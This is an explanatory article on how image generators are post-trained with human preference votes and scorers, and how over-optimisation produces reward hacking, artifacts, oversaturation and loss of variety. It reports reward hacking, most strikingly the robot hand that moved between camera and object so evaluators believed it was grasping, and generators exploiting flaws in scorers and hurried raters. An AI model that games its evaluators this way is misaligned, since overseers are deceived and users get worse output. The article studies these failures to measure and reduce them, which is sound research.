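# Image and video generators trained on human ratings, and the weaknesses of human perception they exploit

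## How human ratings train an image generator

Image and video generators are neural networks that produce pictures or clips from a written description, called a prompt. They learn most of what they can depict from very large collections of captioned images. Developers then adjust them in a shorter second stage called post-training, which relies heavily on human ratings. People compare outputs and pick the ones they like better, and training makes the generator more likely to produce outputs like those. This approach assumes that the picture people prefer in a quick comparison is also the one the user asked for. That is often true, but the problems that arise when it isn't are older than today's image generators.

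In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people two short clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports a failure alongside the successes. A robot hand being trained to grasp an object instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to evaluators to be grasping it. The training relied entirely on the evaluators' approval. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth.

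*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a robot with the same loop that now trains image generators. The rating conditions were also similar to today's. Contractors received a sentence or two of instruction, watched clips one to two seconds long, and took an average of three to five seconds to answer.

### From noise to picture

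Most current image generators are diffusion models or a close variant, flow models. Both rely on a process that gradually adds random noise to an image until only static remains. A network trained on many captioned images at every stage of this process can learn to reverse it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces three mathematical traditions that lead to this idea and shows that all three share a learned velocity field, which gives the direction in which to move any partly noisy image at any noise level.

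Generating a picture then means following directions. The sampler fills the canvas with random noise, computes the direction, moves the image a short way along it, and repeats:

next image = current image + step size × direction(current image, noise level, prompt)

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that the direction leads towards the average of all the clean images still consistent with the noisy one. At the start almost any image is consistent, so the average is a blur and the first steps settle little more than the layout. Edges, textures and lettering come later. McAllister and colleagues used 40 steps in their experiments. The procedure never checks the picture against a list of facts, such as how many fingers a hand has or whether a handle joins its cup. It relies only on regularities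 the network learned from its training images.

A different patch of starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, and so there is something to vote on.

### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a user asks for a cup of coffee and a croissant on a café table, with a folded paper napkin. The generator returns two images, A and B, and the user makes a pairwise comparison by clicking on the better one.

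Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a public web app for this step. After each vote, the app replaced the losing image with a new one, until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, raters agreed more and kept voting for longer when they compared two images and could declare a tie than when they saw four images or couldn't declare ties. The dataset holds over half a million comparisons. Newer collections are about ten times that size. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between the outputs of competing models without knowing which is which.

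Raters choose between two pictures instead of scoring each out of ten because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people compare far more consistently than they score. But each vote carries very little information. It records that the rater preferred picture B to picture A, but not whether they liked B's croissant or its light, or disliked a strange spoon in A.

People cannot vote on every image that a generator makes during training, so developers build a stand-in. This is the preference model, a second network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, the preference score *s*. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning wins and losses into strengths:

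P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Say the preference model gives image A a score of 2.0 and image B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that A will win 73% of the time. The rater picks B. The model had put only 27% on that outcome, so training lowers A's score and raises B's, with a push in proportion to the surprise: 0.73 in this case, where a vote for A would have given a push of only 0.27 the other way. Over millions of votes, whatever tends to win acquires a high score. (Human error needs some allowance. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, because people go on making slips even when one option is plainly better.)

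The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A preference score is therefore a forecast of how an image would fare against another image, rather than a grade for the image on its own. The forecast applies to people similar to those who voted, viewing the images in the same way.

Preference models predict people's choices fairly well, but far from perfectly. Kirstain and colleagues trained a preference model called PickScore on their data, and it matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. They call this superhuman, which is true in a narrow sense, because the annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues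 (2026) compared four scorers on human choices and found accuracies from 60% for CLIP, a general network for matching images to text, up to 88% for the best preference model. Even that model gets about one comparison in eight wrong, and a generator makes hundreds of thousands of images during training, so it has many chances to land on those errors.

More votes do help. Ban and colleagues used the same method to train a generator with preference models from different stages of their own training, and measured how often each resulting generator beat the original.

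| Votes behind the preference model | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Another AI model did the judging, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the tiny gain between the second and third rows is weak evidence of improvement, though the overall gain is more convincing.

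### Three ways to use the votes

The most direct way to change the generator is to follow the gradient of the score. A preference model is a neural network, so calculus can show how each pixel affects the score. The denoising steps are also network computations, so the chain rule can carry the calculation back through them to the generator's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced a version of this method called DRaFT, along with variants that need less computation because they cut the backward pass short. According to a survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher scores faster than reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) repeats a hypothesis from earlier work that gradient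 methods go wrong more easily, because they have direct access to the scorer's gradients, including those that lead to bad results. One demonstration in the DRaFT paper fits this hypothesis. With "cat" as the target class, the method turned the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse" into adversarial images, which are pictures that push a classifier towards a chosen wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use the slope. The generator makes a group of images for the café prompt, the preference model scores each one, and training shifts the generator towards the images that scored above the group's average and away from the rest. Ban and colleagues used groups of 24 images and 48 prompts per update, or 1,152 images in all. Since the method uses only the scores, they can come from any source, including a person. In the McAllister paper, one author spent about four hours voting on 3,200 newly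 generated pairs, and the generator trained directly on those votes over 50 rounds, without a preference model. This demonstration reflects only one rater's taste.

Direct training on pairs is another way to do without a preference model. Developers use stored votes to raise the generator's odds of producing the winning image relative to the losing one. This still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the generator's own likelihoods in place of the scores. *Lens* (2026), a report on an image generator, describes these methods as relatively simple and stable compared with reinforcement learning. However, the stored votes become outdated. They usually cover images from other or older models, so people haven't judged any new tendencies the generator develops during training.

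Production models can combine these methods. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes direct training on pairs to reduce distorted structures, then reinforcement learning to improve aesthetics and fit to the prompt, then a gradient-guided stage to reduce faults such as oversaturation and poor skin texture.

### Reward hacking, and who makes the mistake

All of these methods use votes and scores as proxies for what developers want, which McAllister and colleagues call the "true reward". It includes nicer composition, more expressive lighting and other wishes that nobody can write down as a formula. In pre-training, the data determine a single best solution for the network, which constrains every property of the picture. Post-training loosens this constraint, so properties that the reward doesn't measure can drift.

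Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what developers meant it to measure. Hong and colleagues define it similarly, as a gain on an imperfect proxy that degrades performance on the true objective. Ba and colleagues use a definition that is easier to apply to images, in which scores go up but people judge the pictures to be worse. This definition works well as long as people notice the problem, but it doesn't cover the robot hand, because the reward was high and the human evaluators were satisfied.

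It helps to distinguish the preference model's mistakes from the person's. In the café table example, the trained generator's picture might have three features that the base model's version lacked: a line of garbled lettering across the napkin, a cup handle that does not quite meet the cup, and low morning light, which the prompt never mentioned, falling across the croissant.

The lettering is a scorer exploit, meaning that the preference model scores the output highly but fresh raters would reject it. Anyone who sees the two pictures side by side will notice that the scribble looks out of place. Ban and colleagues found almost the same problem when they audited 205 failures of one of their trained models. Unrequested or garbled text recurred, including strings of nonsense on a napkin in a picture whose prompt asked for no text.

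A rater exploit is an output that raters reward under rating conditions but would reject if they saw its fault or had time to inspect it. For example, someone who compares two pictures of a cup and a croissant for a few seconds might see that the cup has a handle, miss the fault in the handle, and choose based on the croissant. How long people look and what question they have to answer affect which faults they miss.

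By contrast, the rater may still want the morning light even after hearing the prompt again, being told that it doesn't mention morning, and having unlimited time to decide. People would endorse that preference on reflection, so a generator that has learned it has learned something true about its users. Real pictures are harder to sort than this invented one, and deciding whether a popular feature is an exploit requires separate tests.

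These failures need different remedies, as the 2017 project showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected votes only at the start of training and did not update the reward predictor afterwards, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The predictor was extrapolating from old votes to behaviour that no rater had seen, and the researchers concluded that people need to keep voting while training runs. With the robot hand, more votes of the same kind would have continued to reward the illusion, so the remedy was to change what the evaluators could see.

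Ordinary evaluation is much better at catching errors made only by the scorer than errors that human raters also make. After training with several added safeguards, the FLUX.2-dev generator of Ban and colleagues scored 69 points above its base model on the Arena leaderboard. Arena uses a rescaled Bradley-Terry model, in which a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of head-to-head votes. Scorer exploits are unlikely to explain the gain, because the votes came from new people who did not know which model they were looking at and would have marked such exploits down. But these voters would have missed a loose handle behind an attractive croissant, and the final score does not distinguish votes won that way from votes won by good morning light.

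## What happens when a generator is trained too long on a preference score

The pictures improve for a while and then get worse, but the preference score usually keeps rising for as long as training continues, so it doesn't show when the decline begins. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of reinforcement learning methods, lists the usual late symptoms as artifacts, oversaturated colour and a monotonous style.

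### How training finds the scorer's errors

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that a preference model is accurate only for images like those it was trained on. Training it on a wider range of images helps. Ban and colleagues used votes on images from more than 100 generators, and randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation so that their model would depend less on them. But training on a preference model's scores can still lead to outputs unlike any that raters have seen, as it did with the Pong program.

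Suppose the generator makes 24 pictures of the café table. Each score partly reflects what people would choose and is partly error. Training favours the highest-scoring pictures, which may be better than the rest or merely overrated. Early on, some croissants are shapeless and others are good, so real differences in quality determine most of the ranking. After several hundred updates, all the croissants are good, so more of the remaining difference in scores is error, which training still rewards. If the preference model slightly overrates scribbles on napkins, scribbles become more common and then more elaborate. The generator is then making pictures unlike any that people voted on, and the score's errors can be larger for such pictures.

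A common step in reinforcement learning makes this worse. Flow-GRPO, a widely used method for flow models, divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore produce the same training signal as scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, although the second set may differ only by noise. He et al. found that dropping the division reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

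Ba and colleagues describe another way to get the same result. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score varied by prompt. A method that sets the same target for every prompt keeps trying to raise scores that have already reached their limit, and the easiest way to raise them further may be a shortcut. The researchers also trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked its score on HPS, a preference model made by fine-tuning CLIP on human choices. By step 200, the CLIP score had risen 3.4% and HPS had barely changed, so a check at that point would not have shown a problem. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3% and HPS was down 2.8%.

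### The penalty for leaving the base model

The standard precaution is to charge the generator for moving away from its starting point. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this as the general objective behind many methods whose algorithms differ:

maximise: average score − β × distance from the base model

The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the generator favours images that the base model would rarely have produced. The number β sets the price. He and colleagues give the solution that perfect training would reach:

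P_trained(image) ∝ P_base(image) × exp(score / β)

Suppose the base model makes one scribbled napkin for every 100 clean ones, and the preference model overrates scribbled napkins by one point. With β = 1, scribbled napkins become 2.7 times as common relative to clean ones, so there are still fewer than three for every 100 clean ones. With β = 0.2, they become 148 times as common and outnumber the clean ones.

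So the penalty can keep a rare fault rare if it is weighted heavily enough, but it affects improvements in the same way. If the extra point had gone to a better croissant, the formula would have given it the same boost, and a heavy weight on the penalty would have kept the better croissant rare too.

Developers also can't use the exact penalty for flow models because, as *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains, nobody can reliably compute how probable a finished image is under such a model. They instead penalise changes along the denoising path. McAllister and colleagues, for example, use the squared difference between the directions that the base model and the trained model predict. This penalty measures only how much the directions differ, and a small difference may be enough to produce a cup with a broken handle.

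He and colleagues measured the penalty's benefits and drawbacks. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, a reward that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. They also tracked scores from HPSv3, a newer preference model that was not used in training.

| Generator | GenEval (trained on) | HPSv3 (only watched) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
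| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| No penalty, without the standard deviation step | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty with β = 0.01, without the standard deviation step | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The penalty prevented the fall in HPSv3 but removed over a third of the GenEval gain. GARDO, the team's method, applies the penalty to only about 10% of images, the ones that the training reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do. It also resets the reference point to the current generator from time to time. GARDO recovered the GenEval gain, and its HPSv3 score was a little below the base model's. The method works only if the other scorers don't make the same mistakes as the training reward.

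A strong penalty can also block real learning. In a separate test, the team trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The success rate was 1% for the base model, 9% for a generator trained with β = 0.04, and 28% for one trained with no penalty.

Other groups disagree about how much the penalty limits learning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. The score rose by 1.12 points without a penalty and by only 0.14 with one. They conclude that a large β stops the generator from learning and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), however, reports that a small penalty on a newer generator, FLUX2-klein, reduced early reward hacking without lowering any of the final scores. The quality of the anchor may explain part of the disagreement. Many generators make poor pictures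 without guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence while the picture forms. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a strong penalty tied to the unguided model pulls the generator back towards those poor pictures.

Developers can also stop training early, but *GRPO-Guard* (2025) notes that this can leave the generator under-trained, and developers can't tell from the rising score when to stop.

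### One generator, several rewards

Hong and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of how different rewards go wrong. They used Janus-Pro, which builds a picture as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, so their results show that the problem extends beyond diffusion models. They trained it for about 3,000 steps in separate runs. One run used HPS as the reward, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present. A third used a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. Throughout training they tracked eight automatic scores, including those used as rewards.

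The HPS run raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the scores for correct composition and fit to the prompt fell. The curves for this run stop at step 1,200 because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. The detector and alignment runs raised their own scores, while preference, aesthetic and image quality scores fell.

PickScore did not rise consistently in any of the runs, including the one trained on HPS. Both models are supposed to predict which picture people will choose. If the HPS run had produced pictures that people clearly liked better, PickScore should have risen too, so much of the gain in HPS was probably specific to HPS.

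Each reward changed the pictures differently. The HPS run produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistically strong colours, but it rendered objects and their positions less accurately. The detector and alignment runs produced plain scenes focused on the requested object, which was sometimes duplicated or distorted. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar split in diffusion models, where rewards based on checkable rules led to missing or simplified backgrounds. The combined run was steadier, but its pictures still looked oversaturated.

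Every run produced images with broken structure, such as tennis rackets in impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalised these faults.

Models rather than people scored the trained generators, and one of these models gave mixed results. On WISE, a benchmark graded by the vision-language model GPT-4o, HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro's overall score from 0.28 to 0.36, with gains in consistency, realism and aesthetics. The larger version's overall score fell from 0.47 to 0.45 because realism and consistency dropped, although aesthetics rose. The smaller model started out much worse, so it may have had more real improvement to make before the errors outweighed it.

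### Can the scorers see a broken object?

Hong and colleagues then tested the scorers directly on 202 pairs of images they had collected. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, and human annotators had marked one as clean and the other as containing an artifact. The accuracy column counts a tie as half right.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
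| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, chance alone would often produce a result as far from 50% as HPS's. A generator trained on HPS therefore gets almost no consistent push away from artifacts. Out of every 100 such pairs, about 53 would push it towards the clean picture and 47 towards the faulty one. Because faults barely lower the score, if vivid, crowded scenes score well and also tend to contain more broken objects, training will make both more common.

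The aesthetic score is worse than indifferent. It preferred the faulty image in 118 pairs, which is unlikely to be luck, and training on it could actively encourage artifacts. The detector has a different weakness. When it did separate the two images it was usually right, by 46 to 13, but it gave 143 pairs identical scores, and a tie gives training nothing to work with. Even ImageReward, the best of these six, preferred the faulty picture in almost a third of the pairs. (Hong and colleagues built a dedicated artifact detector that did better.)

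The two images in a pair can differ in more than the artifact, so the test doesn't isolate how each scorer responds to the artifact. It also doesn't show why HPS misses artifacts. The network may be unable to detect a twisted racket, or it may have learned accurately from raters who didn't notice twisted rackets or didn't care. Hong and colleagues' annotators were looking for artifacts, whereas the people whose votes trained HPS were choosing the picture they preferred.

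### Following the gradient or sampling

The hypothesis that gradient-based training goes wrong more easily has an intuitive basis. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, argue that reward hacking is a form of this attack, with the generator as the attacker. They measure how exposed a preference model is by its sharpness:

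sharpness = score of the image − lowest score among images very close to it

They average this over many images. High sharpness means that much of an image's score depends on details that a tiny change would destroy, and people are unlikely to care about such details. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with a version of DRaFT and tracked sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so as it rose, the generator's images tended to score lower on these two other preference models. Both models only approximate human judgment. The measurements also come from successive stages of training, so sharpness could have risen and image quality fallen without one causing the other.

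Kim and Sim's remedy is better evidence for the idea, because it changes sharpness directly. Before each update, they nudge the image slightly in the direction that lowers its score and compute the gradient from there. They do the same with the generator's weights. Training this way mainly rewards improvements that remain after a nudge. On one set of prompts, a gradient method called AlignProp had raised HPS from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2. With the nudges, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.5. ReFL, another gradient method, had raised both scores even without the nudges, so gradient methods don't always lower PickScore. In a study that Kim and Sim acknowledge is too small for firm conclusions, 17 people preferred the look of images from the versions trained with nudges 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the generator and method.

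Sampling-based training doesn't use the score's gradient, but it over-optimises too. McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two sampling methods, their own and Flow-GRPO, and no distance penalty. With their own method, picture quality peaked at around 200 rounds, after which the colours grew steadily more saturated. Flow-GRPO improved slowly for about 500 rounds and then began to produce noisy grids and stripes. At round 830, strong horizontal stripes ran through almost every picture, but they were gone by round 835.

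McAllister and colleagues blame noise in the updates. Flow-GRPO trains a generator by adding random disturbances at each step and reinforcing those that happen to end in a high score. Only a small part of each update improves the reward. The rest moves the generator in random directions, and the damage builds up in whatever the reward doesn't measure. Unlike in the failure Kim and Sim describe, the generator drifts into these faults without being rewarded for them.

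In the same paper, McAllister and colleagues replaced their sampled estimate with the true gradient of the reward, and the best prompt-alignment score hardly changed, at 83.7 against 84.3. When they also passed the gradient back through the denoising steps, as DRaFT does, the score fell to 68.8. At least for prompt alignment, having the true gradient seems to matter less than how the training applies it. They did not measure reward hacking in this comparison.

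### What fresh raters made of the results

Most of the evidence so far comes from checking one scorer against another. This can reveal that the scorers disagree, but only people who took no part in the training can show that a picture's high score comes from exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check on both kinds of training. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, on HPS with several methods. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale, with five annotators for each prompt.

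| Generator | Training | HPS | Rated "excellent" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | gradient | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | gradient | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | sampling | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | gradient | 0.289 | 29.4% |

The first three trained generators scored higher than the base model on HPS, but people rated fewer of their pictures excellent. The drop for DRaFT-LV is small enough to be noise, but the other two drops are less likely to be. The sampling method fell between the two gradient methods, which doesn't support simply ranking one family above the other.

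The last row is Shen and colleagues' own method. It scores each picture twice, once with wanted qualities added to the prompt and once with unwanted ones, and trains on the difference. It produced by far the largest gain with human raters and no gain in HPS. Shen and colleagues had an interest in seeing the rival methods do badly, and they implemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves, so the size of the gap should be read with some caution.

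Mao and colleagues found a similar conflict with PickScore. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's score from 21.7 to 22.8, but 12 expert evaluators judged the trained model's images to be lower in quality than the base model's.

Training on a score doesn't always end this way. In *Z-Reward* (2026), professional annotators who did not know which model had made which picture preferred the trained generator's pictures to those it made before training. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found a real gain that an automatic detector overstated. The study compared one image from a generator trained on GenEval with the best of 16 from its base model, chosen by a vision-language model. Labellers judged the trained generator's image correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. In the first check, a detector similar to the training reward showed a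 lead almost twice as large, because it missed more of the base model's correct images than of the trained generator's. Training may have taught the generator to draw objects the way detectors recognise most easily. The labellers judged only correctness, so they would not have recorded a loss of beauty or realism.

Much of the other evidence includes no new human votes. He and colleagues relied on automatic scores, as did Hong and colleagues for their trained generators. Kim and Sim's 17 raters compared two trained versions with each other, which can't show whether either was better than the base model. McAllister and colleagues placed the peak at 200 rounds by their own inspection. The human results from Shen, Mao and Bhatnagar each describe finished generators, so they don't show when during training people begin to turn against pictures that the score still favours.

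Without those votes, some failures are hard to classify. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a prompt that asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and the picture still scored highly. If new raters would mark the picture down for ignoring the prompt, the generator has exploited the scorer. But a hurried rater might also choose the picture with a person in it, in which case the preference model has predicted human choices correctly.

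## Saturated colour, gloss and the loss of variety

Many generated pictures have strong colours, overexposed highlights, smooth skin, a blurred background and a subject in the exact centre. People who work with image generators call this the "AI look". Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* also lists waxy skin and generic compositions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a release post from the maker of the FLUX generators, calls oversaturated textures a known issue in the field.

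A glossy portrait is fine for a user who wanted one, but more is lost when a generator gives the same finish to a charcoal sketch, a passport photo and a Rococo painting. This is style collapse, in which different prompts and samples converge on one look. Training can cause it even if most people prefer that look and the preference model measures their preference perfectly.

### The look depends on the scorer

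Preference models trained on people's votes differ on colour, which casts doubt on the simplest explanation for the AI look, that people vote for bright, colourful pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compared two of these models on inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2, a version of HPS, favoured bright lighting, vivid colours and busy, detailed compositions. PickScore favoured dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. If a liking for vivid colour were strong and universal, both models should have learned it. Their voters may have had different tastes, or may have compared pictures from different generators.

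*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that drifted towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. The generator also sometimes added unrequested people, because the reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. Krea, which sells image-generation tools, examined LAION Aesthetics, a scorer that developers often use to select training images. The company reported in a 2025 release post that the scorer is strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images (quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, 2025).

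Long training exaggerates these tendencies. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator trained on HPSv2 began to produce severely oversaturated pictures at around step 160, while its score kept rising. Training on another scorer, UnifiedReward, failed later. The HPSv2 scores within each group were closer together, so the usual division by the standard deviation magnified smaller differences. The paper's remedy, a reward based on pairwise comparisons, kept the scores further apart and preserved the generator's original style.

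These findings are about scorers, so they give only indirect evidence about which low-level features raise human ratings. A direct test would show people one picture at several levels of saturation, with everything else unchanged, and record which version they preferred. It would then do the same for sharpness, background blur and exposure. The existing human checks mostly compare whole generators, which differ in many ways at once. They do suggest that people stop liking the effect while it still raises the score, since the annotators in the study by Shen and colleagues rated fewer pictures excellent after training on HPS. Voters may like slightly richer colour than the base model provides, and the preference model may extrapolate from their votes to levels of saturation that no voter saw.

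### How a small preference takes over

Suppose the preference model makes no mistakes. For a given prompt, the base model produces style *i* with share qᵢ, the trained generator produces it with share pᵢ, and the style's score is sᵢ. With the distance penalty written out, training maximises

Σ pᵢ sᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The shares must add up to one, so a larger share for one style means smaller shares for others. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one style to another gains nothing. This happens only when sᵢ − β log(pᵢ / qᵢ) has the same value for every style, and solving for the shares gives

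pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(sᵢ / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to one. This is the rule that made scribbled napkins common in the earlier example, but now it applies to styles that people accurately judge to be better or worse.

For example, the base model might make the café picture a plain snapshot 50% of the time, a warm editorial photograph 30% of the time and a glossy advertisement 20% of the time. These styles score 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

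| β | Plain snapshot | Editorial photograph | Glossy advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 11% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

With a one-point gap, voters choose the advertisement 73% of the time and the snapshot 27% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the generator makes a snapshot only about once in 8,900 pictures.

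Training reduces variety because the first term of the objective is an average score, and a mixture of styles can't average higher than its highest-scoring style. Only the penalty favours keeping the others. Training multiplies the ratio of a higher-scoring style's share to a lower-scoring style's share by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in their scores divided by β, so halving β squares that factor.

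If gloss raises the score by a similar amount on every prompt, training makes all of the generator's images glossier. Naming a style in the prompt helps only if the preference model deducts more for ignoring that style than it adds for gloss. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where the deduction was too small. The prompt asked for minimalism, but the generator made an oily, over-rendered image, and the preference model still gave it a high score.

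Pairwise votes can't correct this loss of variety, because a rater sees only two pictures for one prompt. Someone who picks the glossier picture of a café can't know that the generator used the same lighting in its images for the previous fifty prompts. Each vote may be honest and sensible, but the generator that wins them all may still be less useful to someone who wants to explore different ideas.

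### Measuring what disappears

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) credits two papers from 2023, one of which introduced DRaFT, with noticing the trade-off between reward and diversity. It separates semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, which it detects by using a neural network to measure the difference between the pictures in each pair and averaging the results. This average doesn't show whether similar pictures share faces, brushwork or lighting.

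Chen and colleagues call the problem Preference Mode Collapse and built a more detailed test for it, DivGenBench. Chen and colleagues presented the work at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The test has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety, and each prompt asks explicitly for some feature, such as arched eyebrows, Fauvism, three boats or dim lighting. Each kind of variety has its own measure:

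- **Face similarity** is the average similarity between every pair of generated faces, as judged by a face-recognition network. Lower is better.
- **Style coverage** matches each generated picture to the real painting closest to it in style, from a large collection. It estimates what fraction of the collection the generator would reach with unlimited samples, then divides by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
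- **Layout spread** compares the positions of objects in several pictures made from one prompt, and is higher when they overlap less.
- **Tonal spread** adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across all the pictures.

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS using DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and Shen and colleagues' SRPO. They compared these with a method of their own, D²-Align.

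| Generator | HPS | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two generators with the highest HPS scores did worst on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of the base model's style coverage and well over half of its tonal spread. Because the prompts asked for different faces, styles and lighting, these losses are also failures to follow instructions. The researchers' examples include nearly identical faces for different people, and pictures with the usual bright finish when the prompt asked for black and white.

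Adding CLIP's text-matching score to the reward raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tonal spread from 0.168 to 0.316, though both stayed below the base model's. With DanceGRPO, the same addition improved tonal spread but reduced style coverage from 0.130 to 0.108. A reward for following the prompt therefore only partly prevents the loss of variety, even when the prompt names a style.

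People noticed the collapse when asked about variety. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose the generator that best showed the requested variety and avoided repetition. For lighting and colour, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choice among the five generators would have given each 20%.

### Correcting the direction of the reward

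D²-Align changes the prompt that the preference model uses for scoring. HPS turns the picture and the prompt into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the score measures how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that if they added the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture, its score fell. They therefore looked for a general correction of this kind, in the form of a vector *b* that they could apply to any prompt's embedding:

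corrected prompt = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

Here e₊ is the prompt's embedding with *b* added, and e₋ is the embedding with *b* subtracted, both rescaled to the same length. The researchers first freeze the generator and train *b* for 3,000 steps to maximise the corrected scores of the generator's ordinary pictures. Then they freeze *b* and train the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps. This probably works because ordinary pictures already do well under the corrected score, so extra gloss raises it less. SRPO is similar but uses hand-picked words, and the learned vector did better than such words in the researchers' tests.

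D²-Align scores better than the base model on every measure in the table, but the comparison with the two collapsed generators is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained those for 300 steps, and SRPO and D²-Align for only 20. A generator with less training has had less time to collapse, although the number of steps isn't a perfect guide because the methods learn at different speeds.

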